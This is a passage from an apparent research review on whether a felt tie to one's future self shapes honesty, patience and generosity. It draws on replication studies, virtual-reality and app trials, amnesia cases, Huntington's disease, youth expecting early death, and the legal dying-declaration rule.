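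Neither replication found the expected effect. If the 314 people were split evenly into two groups, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a difference of a tenth. Quinten also combined her data with the original results. She concluded that the effects either don't exist, are smaller than the original researchers reported, or depend on circumstances that nobody has examined.

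In the delinquency replication, Quinten found no sign that the letter made people's future selves more vivid to them. The replication is good evidence against using the letter to prevent delinquency, but weaker evidence against the theory, because vividness, the supposed cause, did not seem to change. In the investment replication, vividness rose by 0.41 standard deviations, but people did not invest more cautiously. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, though it concerns risk-taking rather than dishonesty.

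One objection is that a letter of 100 to 300 words is a very small exercise. Quinten takes this seriously and suggests testing less subtle exercises on people whose short-sightedness already causes them trouble. She had tried a longer exercise, in which people wrote e-mails about future experiences over a week. Among 210 participants, it had no relevant effect on unhealthy eating. Too few of them smoked or drank for her to learn anything about those habits.

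### Cheating on a quiz

In the second study from 2013, van Gelder, Hershfield and Nordgren gave people a real chance to cheat. Students wearing virtual reality headsets did brief exercises in front of a virtual mirror, which showed either their present face or an aged version of it. Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues (2015) report in *Friends with My Future Self* that the students then took a trivia quiz, supposedly as an optional extra, and could win cash for a high score. The questions were so hard that an honest high score was nearly impossible, but the answers were on the last page of the booklet. Students who had seen their aged face were less likely to claim a high score.

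This result is much closer than any rating of bargaining tactics to the copy's temptation to report forty checks after making thirty. It also comes from an experiment, unlike the anagram result from 2012.

But any elderly face might have had the same effect. A student who has just looked at an elderly person may think of her grandmother, or of death, and behave more honestly as a result. The cheating experiment did not rule this out, because its comparison group saw their own young faces. One of the experiments on aged faces and saving avoided the problem by showing its comparison group an aged stranger. Quinten did not repeat the quiz, so her results do not directly contradict the cheating experiment, but a single experiment with students is weak evidence.

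### A week of messages from 2028

Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues then moved from the laboratory to two Dutch secondary schools, where they recruited 133 pupils aged 16 to 19. They made each pupil a Facebook contact with the pupil's own name and face. At the school in Haarlem, the contact represented the pupil 15 years older, with the year 2028 in the background. It sent a message every day for a week, and the pupil had to reply. The messages began with the following year and worked up to 15 years ahead. In one, the contact asked the pupil to describe an ordinary day three years in the future. At the school in Hoorn, the contact represented the pupil's present self and asked questions such as what the pupil had done the day before.

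Before the messages began and a week after they ended, pupils reported how often in the past week they had done nine things, including skipping school, drinking, stealing and hitting someone. On a scale where 1 means "never" and 2 means "1 or 2 times", the average fell from 1.27 to 1.23 in Haarlem and rose from 1.36 to 1.40 in Hoorn. The difference between these changes was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

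The researchers assigned whole schools so that pupils in different groups would not discuss the study with each other. This was sensible, but anything else that happened at only one school could also explain the result. The figures for each item suggest that something else did happen. About two fifths of the difference came from truancy, which rose in Hoorn from 1.38 to 1.68. In Haarlem, none of the pupils who finished the study reported skipping school in either week, so the messages could not have reduced truancy there. Anything that led Hoorn pupils to skip more school that week, such as a dull timetable, would have made the messages look effective.

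Only 87 of the 133 pupils finished. More dropped out in Haarlem than in Hoorn, and those who dropped out had reported slightly more misbehaviour at the start.

The items closest to dishonesty do not support the theory. Average reports of stealing, from shops or from people, did not change at either school. The original list also had a tenth item, about cheating on tests and exams. Cheating rose slightly in Haarlem (1.35 to 1.38) and fell in Hoorn (1.24 to 1.14), the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They left this item out because they had not checked whether both schools held tests during the study. That is a good reason, but they thought of it only in hindsight, and including the item raises p to 0.14.

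Some of the results fit the theory. The future self became more vivid for pupils in Haarlem but not for those in Hoorn. Across both schools, pupils whose future selves became more vivid tended to report less misbehaviour than before (a correlation of −0.23). But the pupils chose how seriously to take the messages, and a pupil having a calm and sensible week may have both answered them thoughtfully and stayed out of trouble.

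### Convicted men and first-year students

Later trials used longer or more immersive exercises. In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior* (van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues, 2022), 24 convicted men, aged about 24 on average, alternated between inhabiting a virtual version of their present self and one ten years older. As his older self, each man sorted his current habits into helpful and harmful ones and gave his younger self advice, which he then heard played back.

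Two trials tested FutureU, a smartphone app that sends users messages from an aged version of themselves. In *A Novel Smartphone-Based Intervention Aimed at Increasing Future Orientation*, Mertens, Siezenga and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 176 first-year university students in the Netherlands either to use a prototype for three weeks or only to set goals. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) assigned 321 more students to an improved app, three half-hour virtual reality sessions, or goal-setting alone.

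These researchers all asked about "self-defeating behaviour", which brings a quick benefit and possible harm later. It includes drinking, overspending and missing classes, so it is much broader than dishonesty.

| Trial | Vividness of the future self | Felt connection | Self-defeating behaviour, as people reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, virtual reality, 24 convicted men, no randomly assigned comparison group | Rose | No significant change | Fell from 3.3 to 2.8 kinds in a week (p = 0.07, one-sided) |
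| 2023, app, 176 students | Rose by 0.22 standard deviations after the first week | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| 2026, app, 107 students against 107 | Rose by 0.49 | Rose by 0.43 | No significant effect |
| 2026, virtual reality, 107 students against the same 107 | Rose by 0.35 | Rose by 0.43 | No significant effect |

The result for the convicted men would matter most if it were solid, because they have more to change than psychology students do. Among the 21 who answered a week later, the number who reported drinking fell from eleven to six, and the number who reported overspending fell from fifteen to eleven. But people who join a study after an unusually bad week tend to have a better one next, whatever the researchers do. Van Gelder and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving questionnaires, a week apart, to 23 other male offenders who had no session in virtual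 reality. Those men did not change significantly, but they had less room to improve, because they started with 2.3 kinds of self-defeating behaviour on average, compared with 3.3 for the men who had the session.

The researchers rightly describe their findings as modest and tentative, though the paper's title is worded more confidently. The session may also have had an unwelcome effect. A week later, the men saw fewer opportunities ahead of them than they had just after taking off the headset. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that the session made the men notice how much their past choices had limited their prospects.

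The 2026 trial is the best test of the theory so far. It made students feel closer to their future selves, by slightly more than the 2012 writing experiment did, and this time the change was clearly significant (p = 0.001). But the students did not report behaving better. Their average marks, which came from university records and so did not depend on their honesty, were no higher either. Students in the virtual reality group did report more progress on their weekly goals, but they had also met a researcher every week to go over those goals, which may be enough to explain the difference.

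Felt connection also faded. By the six-month follow-up, the students had lost most of the ground they had gained on the comparison group.

### Would a stronger exercise work?

Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that changing deeply embedded habits may take a stronger, more focused or more sustained exercise. This is possible, but researchers have already tried exercises ranging from a single letter to three weeks of daily messages, and the longest have not produced the clearest effects on behaviour. This explanation would be more convincing if its supporters said how strong an exercise has to be and what result would change their minds.

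They can argue more convincingly that the students were the wrong people to test. *The DID-guide* (Mertens and van Gelder, 2025) says the overall aim of an exercise of this kind is to reduce delinquency. The students tested were first-years, nearly 90% of them women and most of them studying education or psychology, and they probably commit few offences to begin with. An exercise could work on people who are often tempted to steal or cheat, yet have no visible effect on these students.

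The trial was also too small to detect an effect of a plausible size. Suppose the correlation of −0.33 with cheating on anagrams in Study 4 of the 2012 paper is entirely causal, which is the most favourable assumption for the theory. Raising felt connection by 0.43 standard deviations should then reduce cheating by about 0.14 standard deviations. The 2026 trial could have missed an effect that small, because the uncertainty about the app's effect after three weeks was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 800 people in each of two groups, and none of these experiments had more than 463 people in total.

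## Does a weaker tie to the future self make people more generous or less?

The copy exists for only one day, so it can be patient beyond that day only for the sake of other people, such as those who will cross the footbridge. It therefore matters whether people who feel distant from their future selves also care less about others.

Parfit's experience suggests that a weaker tie to the future self makes people care more about others. He stopped believing in a deep further fact about identity and, writing that "other people are closer," said he had become less concerned about his own future and more concerned about other people's lives.

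The simple model gives a more modest version of this prediction. Suppose a student will receive $6 in a year, and she can keep it or promise it to a children's charity, where it would do as much good for a child as for her. The delay is the same either way, so d makes no difference. She keeps the money if c, her tie to herself in a year, is larger than the weight she gives to a child she will never meet. If that weight is 0.6, she keeps the money when c is 0.8 and gives it away when c is 0.4. She gives in the second case because she cares less about her future self, while her concern for the child is unchanged.

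The rival view is that concern for a later self and concern for other people both depend on the ability to take seriously someone who isn't here now. *A future beyond ourselves* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people think about distant times and distant people in similar ways. People who steeply discount their own later rewards also tend to discount rewards for strangers. Other psychologists describe moral concern as starting with oneself and spreading outward. On this view, a man who doesn't care about himself at seventy will hardly care about strangers alive then.

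### Giving away next year's money

The best evidence for Parfit's side comes from *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013). In its first study, 125 adults had a one-in-four chance of winning $6 and decided in advance how to divide it between themselves and the charity Save the Children. Half of them would get the money in a week and half in a year. Afterwards they rated how connected they felt to the person they would be in a year.

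Among the 62 people whose money was a year away, those who felt more connected to their future selves gave less (a correlation of −0.26). For money due in a week, connection and giving were unrelated (0.04). The difference between the two halves was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Both halves gave generously, averaging $3.91 from next week's money and $4.36 from next year's.

The second study was an experiment with 155 people and the same $6. To make half of them feel less connected to their future selves than the other half, the researchers combined two exercises from the 2011 experiments on patience. One was considering two or ten reasons, and the other was reading that people stay the same or change. These exercises had no effect on gifts from next week's money. When the money was a year away, people who had read about change gave more, by about 0.85 standard deviations, going by the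 published test statistics. A third study, with 140 Columbia University students, used only the reading passages and showed the same pattern, with a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations.

Including money due in a week makes these experiments much more convincing. If reading about change had just put people in a giving mood, they should have given more of next week's money too. A demand effect is still possible, because participants rated their connection to themselves in a year just before dividing the money. Those whose money was due in a year could have more easily guessed what the researchers were looking for.

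The third study also asked students to choose between money tomorrow and money in a year. Students who had read about change chose the later sum 18.0 times out of 32 on average, compared with 21.6 for the others. Among those whose $6 was a year away, students who were more patient with their own money gave less to charity (a correlation of −0.30), which is the opposite of what the rival view predicts. Concern for reputation, confidence in investing and expected changes in taste did not explain the gifts.

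In all of these studies, however, the giver's future self paid, and when that self was only a week away, expecting to change made people no more generous. The experiments therefore show that people who feel distant from a later self are freer with that self's money, but not that they will give up anything today. Bartels and colleagues also point out that their tasks forced people to choose between a charity and themselves, and that the pattern could be different where the two don't compete.

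In their fourth study, 68 participants each listed ten people, from their dearest friend to an acquaintance, then imagined dividing $155 between one of them now and themselves up to 50 years later. When the researchers averaged the answers for each of the 21 choices, participants gave more where they felt closer to the other person than to their future self, with a correlation of 0.71. Within a typical individual, the correlation was only 0.34 or 0.10, depending on whether the person divided the money or rated the connections first. Whatever they believed about identity, most people would give more to a close friend than to an acquaintance and value money less if it is decades away.

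A pilot for that study compared how close people felt to their later selves and to other people. On a 100-point scale, they felt on average about 20 points closer to their dearest friend than to themselves in 30 years, but 11 points closer to themselves in 50 years than to the acquaintance at the bottom of their list. Strangers would get very little if closeness alone decided who got the money, but the people in the first study gave most of theirs to children they had never met, presumably because the children needed it more.

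Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these studies. The stakes were also tiny, since a one-in-four chance of $6 is worth $1.50 on average.

### Feeling responsible for future generations

Law and colleagues asked Americans how much they agreed with statements including one that people today must protect future generations even if it means "tightening our belts now". Their ten studies had 11,261 participants. In data from 7,212 of them, future self-continuity correlated positively with felt responsibility, at 0.21, so the two measures share about 4% of their variation.

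A second measure, how much people agreed with statements about considering the future consequences of their actions, correlated much more strongly with felt responsibility (0.54). Someone who habitually thinks ahead may therefore feel responsible for later generations without feeling especially close to her own future self.

Law and colleagues also ran two large, preregistered experiments. In each, some participants listed ways they would be the same in 25 years, while a comparison group described their daily routine.

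| Experiment | People in all groups | Effect on felt connection | Effect on felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,598 | Rose by 0.39 standard deviations | Rose by 0.24 |
| Repeat | 2,674 | Rose by 0.41 | No significant change (0.06 lower) |

If changing the connection affected feelings of responsibility as much as the correlation suggests, they would rise by about 0.08 (0.4 × 0.21). The first result is three times that size, and the second is a slight fall. Although the procedure was the same, the two results differ by more than chance would normally produce. Law and colleagues accept that they cannot claim strengthening the connection makes people feel more responsible.

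One exercise in the repeat study did raise felt responsibility, by 0.15 standard deviations. It asked people to describe a sacrifice they had made for future generations, so it was about other people rather than their own future. But that group was about a sixth smaller than the others, perhaps because people who could think of no such sacrifice dropped out.

All these results concern what people say, and people can say they feel responsible for those living in the next century without giving anything up. The correlation could also come from a third factor, such as age or wealth. The national survey of savings showed that older and richer Americans report more connection to their future selves, and they might also find it easier to contemplate spending less.

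### Monks and nuns who deny a lasting self

Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns spend years studying the doctrine that there is no lasting self, whereas most people who read a passage about personal change probably forget it within days. Their tradition teaches that accepting this doctrine reduces selfishness and the fear of death. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *Death and the Self* by comparing monastics in India with four other groups.

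| Group | Connection to the future self (0–100) | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Never gave up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 26% (Christian), 31% (nonreligious) |

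The connection score averages ratings for one week, one year and five years ahead. Of the 520 people who gave these ratings, 60 were monastics, and all 60 answered 0 for five years.

The fear score comes from 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, who rated reasons for fearing death in a year's time. The monastics feared losing the self far more than any other group did, even though the doctrine is supposed to remove that fear. But their total score for fear of death, which also covered matters such as the effect on their families, was higher than the Hindus' and about the same as the other groups'.

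In the medicine task, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and owned a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain ranging from one month to more than five years. Of the 240 monastics, 72% kept the dose every time, even when it would have given the stranger more than ten times as much extra time.

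Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against Parfit's prediction, because the people who reported by far the weakest tie to their future selves were the least willing to give up six months of future life for someone else.

When all 60 people in a group give the same answer, they may be reporting what they have learned rather than how they feel. Nichols and colleagues suspect something like this of the monastics. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self, which argument can remove, and an inborn sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. The researchers suggest that monastics still feel like the same person throughout this life because they remember their pasts as their own. The doctrine may have undermined only the idea that this person survives into the next life, in which case death would be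 the end of the only self they still believe in.

Monastics also differ from the other groups in many ways besides doctrine. Nichols and colleagues consider whether monastics keep the medicine because they expect to do more good with six months than a stranger would. The choices were imaginary, so the researchers call for studies of actual behaviour. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese did not do the medicine task, so we can't tell whether the result is specific to monastics or common among Tibetan Buddhists.

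The monastics may also have read the fear scale backwards. It ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the answers so that high scores meant more fear. If the monastics did misread it, their true average would be 2.26, close to the 2.23 averaged by thirty Buddhist scholars who were asked to answer as a good Buddhist should. The match may be a coincidence, and the paper reports no sign that the monastics misread the scale. They also appeared more attached to their own lives in the medicine task, which did not use this scale.

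### Generosity that other people can see

Several experiments ask people to think about the future without trying to change how connected they feel to their future selves. In *Back to the future* (2022), Cernadas Curotto, Sander and colleagues had 48 people spend one minute either thinking about the future or naming animals. Those who thought about the future then helped more in a computer game. The sample is very small, but the study at least measured behaviour.

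*Short-sighted greed* (Sjåstad, 2019) examined the motive for giving. 410 Americans focused on either the immediate or the long-run benefits of their choices, then imagined winning $100 that they could share with someone who had won nothing. Some read that the recipient would learn their name and see their photograph, while others read that their own identity would stay hidden.

When the gift was public, people who focused on the future gave $27.67 on average, compared with $20.34 for those who focused on the present. When it was private, they gave $21.00 and $23.65 respectively, which is not a significant difference. Thinking about the future seems to have reminded people that they benefit from being generous when others know about it. Someone who will never meet those others again would not get that benefit.

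The evidence that publicity made the difference is only moderately strong (p = 0.036), and Sjåstad recommends a larger replication. He reports more support from another, preregistered experiment with 472 people, in which all choices were public. Those who focused on the future offered $33.01 to a malaria charity, compared with $23.60 for those who focused on the present. They also said they had thought more about their reputation, and adjusting for this left a difference of only $0.96. But participants answered the questions about reputation after choosing, so some may have been explaining a gift they had already made. All the money was hypothetical. No group chose without instructions, so focusing on the present may have made people less generous, rather than focusing on the future making them more generous.

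### Do these results conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from a difference in who paid. In *Selfless giving*, the future self paid, and people who felt distant from that self gave more. In Law's surveys, nobody paid. A woman could readily give away $6 of next year's money because she expects to change, and still feel slightly less responsible than her neighbour for people born in 2100.

The studies also measure different attitudes to the future. Of the 71 articles that *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* reviewed, only 26 measured similarity or connection to the future self. Others measured how vividly people imagine that self or how positively they feel about it. Sjåstad's participants thought about long-run benefits, which people can do even if their future self feels like a stranger. His results therefore provide little evidence about how a weak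 tie affects generosity.

The first of two remaining conflicts is between the first study in *Selfless giving* and Law's surveys. Both compared people with one another, but those who felt more connected to their future selves gave less in *Selfless giving* and felt more responsible in Law's surveys. The correlation of −0.26 in *Selfless giving* comes from 62 people, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated for this report, runs from about −0.48 to just below zero, so the true correlation could be close to zero. Law's estimate of 0.21 is far more precise, but it concerns an attitude rather than actual giving.

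The other conflicting result comes from the monastics. In the medicine task, as in *Selfless giving*, a later self bore the loss from giving, yet the people who denied their tie to that self protected it most. If they meant their answers, a weak tie does not reliably make people generous, even when a later self bears the loss. But their answers were so uniform that they seem more likely to have been reciting doctrine, in which case the study provides no evidence about people who really do feel disconnected.

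Neither view has good evidence that the tie to a future self changes how much people care about others. In *Selfless giving*, the tie changed how much people kept for themselves, and their concern for others seems to have come from elsewhere. The Columbia students who scored higher on a questionnaire about sympathy for people in trouble gave more (a correlation of 0.25), though this link was no longer significant after adjustment for the other measures. In the model, a person who felt no tie to her future self and no sympathy for strangers would have no reason to give them anything at her own expense today.

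## How do people behave when they cannot imagine a future or expect a short life?

Everyone in the studies of felt connection could expect to be alive the following week, including the Buddhist monastics who denied having a lasting self. Even the people whose situations are closest to the copy's lack only part of an ordinary future. Those with a certain kind of amnesia have a future but cannot picture it. Others expect their lives to be short because of an inherited disease, a violent neighbourhood or a fatal wound. There is fairly good evidence about patience in people with amnesia, some about how much people invest in themselves when they expect to die early, and almost none about honesty.

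### A man who could not picture tomorrow

After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a man known to researchers as K.C. could not recall a single experience from his life. He still knew facts about himself, such as that he had graduated from high school and had once visited New Orleans. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. said after fifteen seconds that he didn't know. Tulving asked what his mind was like as he tried to think about it, and K.C. answered, "Blank, I guess." He compared it to being told to find a chair in a room with nothing in it.

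K.C.'s accident had badly damaged his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people seem to need both to relive past events and to imagine future ones in detail. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, found that he still discounted later rewards about as steeply as healthy people did. If people wait for later rewards because they can picture themselves enjoying them, he should have been very impatient instead.

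Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, describes the task and compares K.C. and five other amnesic patients with 20 healthy adults. On each trial, the patient chose between a smaller imaginary sum now and either $100 or $2,000 after a delay of one week to ten years. The immediate offer started at half the later sum, then rose when the patient chose to wait and fell when he took the money, in smaller and smaller steps. After six choices, the offer was close to the immediate sum that the patient valued as much as the later one.

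At least a month later, everyone did the task again, this time with cues. Before each set of choices, they imagined an event from their own lives that was due at about the same time as the later sum, such as a granddaughter's birthday party in a month. The same exercise made people more patient in the experiments that Rösch and colleagues combined.

The scores below are in standard deviations from the healthy average. A negative score means less patience in the first two columns, and a smaller increase in patience from the cues in the last column.

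| Patient | Patience for $100 | Patience for $2,000 | Gain from cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | 0.02 | 0.34 | −1.76 |
| D.A. | 0.84 | 0.18 | −0.93 |
| D.G. | −0.31 | −0.55 | 0.66 |
| L.D. | −0.57 | 0.69 | −0.49 |
| B.L. | 0.00 | −0.08 | 1.20 |
| S.N. | −0.66 | −0.35 | −0.59 |

Without cues, the six patients average about −0.1 for the smaller sum and almost exactly 0 for the larger one. About a quarter of healthy people would fall below even the least patient score.

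The patients' explanations also give no sign that they pictured a future self. Four of them, including K.C., said they had gone by a "gut feeling". D.A. had estimated inflation and interest rates, which he knew about from his former profession. When Kwan pressed K.C. on how he might spend the money, K.C. kept answering that he supposed he would put it in the bank.

### What K.C. still had

K.C. knew that he had a future. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that he could explain that the past is fixed and that he could change the future "by doing different things". On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, his score for living for present pleasure was in the lowest 1%, and his scores for future orientation were among his highest. He had been something of a daredevil before the accident.

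K.C. waited for the money even though he lacked a detailed picture of his later self. He also lacked many of the links that Parfit counted as psychological connectedness, because the man who received the money would remember nothing about choosing it. We don't know how connected K.C. felt to that man, since he was given a questionnaire about attitudes to time, not the circles scale. The result counts against the idea that patience requires a vivid picture of one's future self, but it leaves open whether patience requires feeling connected to that self.

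K.C.'s choices probably did not come from habits of thrift formed when he could still picture his future. His life before the accident does not suggest much thrift, and Craver and colleagues mention another patient, H.C., whose amnesia dates from early in her development. Her choices between sooner and later rewards were also indistinguishable from those of healthy people. A different research group found normal discounting in SG, a man who lost his memories after a cardiac arrest. According to *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2018), he could imagine fictitious events unrelated to himself, but no events in his own future.

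Two laboratories agree that amnesic patients choose normally without cues, but they disagree about whether cues to imagine a future event make them more patient. In Kwan's study, D.G. and B.L. became at least as patient after imagining an event as healthy people typically did, while K.C. gained much less. *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus* (Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie, 2015) reports that cues made no difference to the second laboratory's patients. That laboratory asked patients to imagine spending an exact sum in an invented scene, such as $54 at a bar in a month, whereas Kwan used the patients' real plans. A grandfather can know that a birthday party is coming, and that he will want a present for it, without being able to picture the party.

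### Reasons for caution

All of this money was imaginary. Kwan points to several studies in which healthy people discounted real and imaginary money alike, but that may not hold for patients who have to live through the wait. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) let seven amnesic patients choose between seeing a photograph immediately with thick lines across it and waiting up to 25 seconds to see it without them. The same patients chose normally between imaginary sums of money, but their choices about the photographs were abnormal. They kept choosing to wait as the delays grew longer, while healthy people increasingly settled for the obscured photograph, so the abnormality wasn't impatience. Perhaps the patients had trouble using their memory of earlier waits to judge whether the next one was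 worthwhile.

The groups are also tiny, because this kind of amnesia is rare. The researchers calculated that a similar comparison of six patients with 14 healthy people could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.26 standard deviations or more. Any one study could easily miss a moderate loss of patience, though it is reassuring that the patients' scores fall on both sides of the healthy average.

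Some patients with other conditions do become impatient. *Subjective Time in Dementia*, a review, reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems discount more steeply the more trouble they have remembering and imagining events. This fits the idea that patience needs a vivid future, but Alzheimer's disease also damages other abilities needed to weigh a choice. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues (2021) note in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* that damage to this region, which lies behind the forehead, causes both steep discounting and poor imagination of the future. K.C. and the others had the poor imagination without the steep discounting, so these patients' impatience probably has a different cause, such as trouble judging what a reward is worth.

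None of these experiments tested honesty, but one concerned losses. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson suggested that people who feel connected to their future selves cheat less because they anticipate the guilt. If so, people who can't imagine feeling bad later might care less about later trouble. Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024), in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, asked six amnesic patients to choose between losing some money now and losing $100 later. Healthy people discount losses less than gains, and one explanation is that they dread waiting for a loss. The patients also discounted losses less, to about the same degree. They seem to have known that a later loss would be unpleasant without being able to picture it, although losing hypothetical money is very different from feeling ashamed of a lie.

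### Huntington's disease and the value of a degree

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys a person's control of movement and ability to think. Symptoms usually begin in the thirties or forties, and the disease is fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so which siblings inherit it is close to random. A person can learn whether they have it from a genetic test or from early symptoms.

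Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk but differed in whether they turned out to have the disease. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy is about 1.0, so a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with about 10% less college attendance. For example, if 50% of one group go to college, about 45% would go in a similar group whose life expectancy is 10% shorter.

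A perfectly patient person would do the same, though it looks like impatience. Suppose that college costs a woman $100,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises her pay by $5,000 a year from the age of 22. If she works until 65, she earns an extra $215,000. If she expects to stop work at 40, the extra pay comes to only $90,000, and she would lose money by going. This calculation doesn't discount the future, and it weights her self at 39 the same as her self today. In the simple model, her prognosis lowers d, the factor for time and risk, while c, her tie to her later self, can stay at 1.

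The same reasoning applies to health. A woman who expects to die at 50 gains less from quitting smoking, or from screening for a cancer that mostly kills people over 70, than someone who expects a long life. Even Brink, who demands equal concern for all parts of a life, could approve if she kept smoking and skipped the screening.

To find out whether carriers are also impatient, researchers would have to offer them choices over periods they will almost certainly survive. A 25-year-old carrier is nearly as likely as her non-carrier sister to live to collect $60 in 50 days. If she took $40 today much more often than her sister did, her shorter life could not easily explain the difference. Researchers can't use college attendance to test this, because most of the benefits of college arrive decades later.

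A shorter horizon may not explain the whole gap in education, either. The disease can affect thinking and mood before doctors diagnose it, which may make studying harder. Someone who has just learned that she will get the illness that killed her father may also drop out of college from grief. Both would make the effect of life expectancy look larger than it is. Even so, this is the best evidence that people invest less in themselves when they expect less time to benefit, and it concerns real decisions with large sums at stake. The carriers do have future selves, but those selves won't last as long as those of their brothers and sisters, and nobody measured how close the carriers feel to their future selves.

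### Young people who expect to die early

Criminologists similarly suggest that a boy who expects to be dead at 25 has little reason to worry about how a criminal record will affect his career at 40, so he may prefer immediate rewards. Brezina, Tekin and Topalli (2009), in *Might Not Be a Tomorrow*, combined national survey data with interviews with active street offenders. Like earlier researchers, they found that young people who expected an early death committed more crime.

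Expecting to die young may not cause crime, because a dangerous neighbourhood can produce both. A boy who has been to two friends' funerals has good reason to think he may die young. He may also carry a gun and join a gang for protection, and would do so even if he expected a long life.

An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Take 1,000 boys in a violent district and 1,000 in a safe one.

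| District | Boys who expect to die early | Share of boys who offend, whatever they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 400 | 40% |
| Safe | 50 | 10% |

Expecting to die early makes no difference to offending in either district. But a researcher who pooled all 2,000 boys would find that 37% of those who expect to die early offend, compared with 22% of the rest. Adjusting for neighbourhood would remove this gap, but surveys rarely record everything that makes one boy's life more dangerous than his neighbour's.

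Following the same people over time helps to establish whether they expected an early death before or after they got into trouble. In 2009 Iris Borowsky and colleagues analyzed data on more than 20,000 American adolescents. About one in seven thought they had at least an even chance of dying before 35, and this group was more likely to report an arrest or an injury from a fight in later interviews. Adolescents who had already been arrested or injured were also more likely to expect an early death later. In 2016 Alex Piquero reported that serious young offenders who expected to die early offended more over the following several years.

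So the belief that one will die early is not merely a result of committing crimes. But danger at home or in the street can last for years, and it could produce the belief at 15 and the arrest at 17 without either causing the other. These studies make it plausible that expecting an early death contributes to crime, but they can't show how much.

They also provide little evidence about honesty, since offences such as fighting and selling drugs need not involve deceiving anyone. It is also unclear whether the young people felt detached from their future selves. Like Rae's sailors, a boy may feel close to his older self but doubt that he will live that long. If so, he is like the carriers of the Huntington's mutation, who also expect less time, though his estimate is much less reliable than a genetic test.

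### Reminders of death

In some experiments, thinking about death has made people care more about the future rather than less. Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012), in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, studied how people share resources with others who will benefit either now or later. People usually give less when the others will benefit later. The researchers expected a reminder of death to reverse this, because it would make people want to leave something lasting behind, and that is what they found.

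The researchers ran a second experiment to find out why. According to Herbert's *Legacy in Mind*, people who had thought about death became more generous because they wanted to feel connected to those who would inherit the future, and to live on through them. This motive doesn't depend on having a future self. For example, a woman can want to help build a bridge that will stand for a century, knowing that she will see very little of that century.

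A reminder of death may also affect how people treat their own money. Dolan (2015), in *Thinking about death makes people value the future, study suggests*, describes a study by Nicholas Kelley and Brandon Schmeichel in which thinking about death made people value future money more. Kelley and Schmeichel saw reasons for an effect in either direction, because death is a reminder that the future may never come, but the plans and goals that help give people's lives meaning can only be fulfilled in the future.

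Both findings need replication, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the legacy experiments. Related research gives reason for doubt. In the best-known experiments on reminders of death, people who wrote about their own death became more hostile to critics of their country. About twenty laboratories repeated one of these experiments in a project called Many Labs 4 and found no such effect, although defenders of the theory behind it dispute the analysis. That experiment measured loyalty to one's country, so the failed replication doesn't refute the work on generosity, but both used much the same method to remind people of death.

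The participants also had as much life ahead of them after the experiment as before, because the reminder of death changed only what they were thinking about. A student who has just read about a fatal accident can want to leave a legacy and still have sixty years to build one. It is unknown whether someone with only an afternoon left would react the same way.

### The dying declaration

For centuries, courts in England and in countries that inherited its law have assumed that people who are about to die tell the truth. Judges normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, partly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The dying declaration is an exception. If a stabbed man believes he is dying and names his attacker, a witness may repeat his words at the murder trial.

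In *R v Woodcock*, a murder case from 1789, Chief Baron Eyre gave the classic justification for admitting dying declarations as evidence. He said that at the point of death "every motive to falsehood is silenced", and that the solemnity of the situation binds a person as firmly as an oath in court. The rule therefore depends on whether the speaker believes she is dying. In 1933 the US Supreme Court considered a sick woman's statement to her nurse that her husband had poisoned her. The Court held that this was not a dying declaration, because she had not given up hope of recovery when she made it. Under the American federal rule, the speaker doesn't have to die, as long as she expected to die at the time and cannot testify.

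Critics have long pointed out that a dying man may still lie, to ruin an old enemy or to protect the son who stabbed him. He may also be mistaken. The legal scholar Bryan Liang argued in 1998 that injury, lack of oxygen and drugs often leave dying people too confused to be reliable. The committee that drafted the federal rule conceded that the religious justification no longer convinces everyone, but thought it could "scarcely be doubted" that dying people feel powerful psychological pressure. In support it cited a legal treatise and Eyre's remarks from 1789, but no study of dying people.

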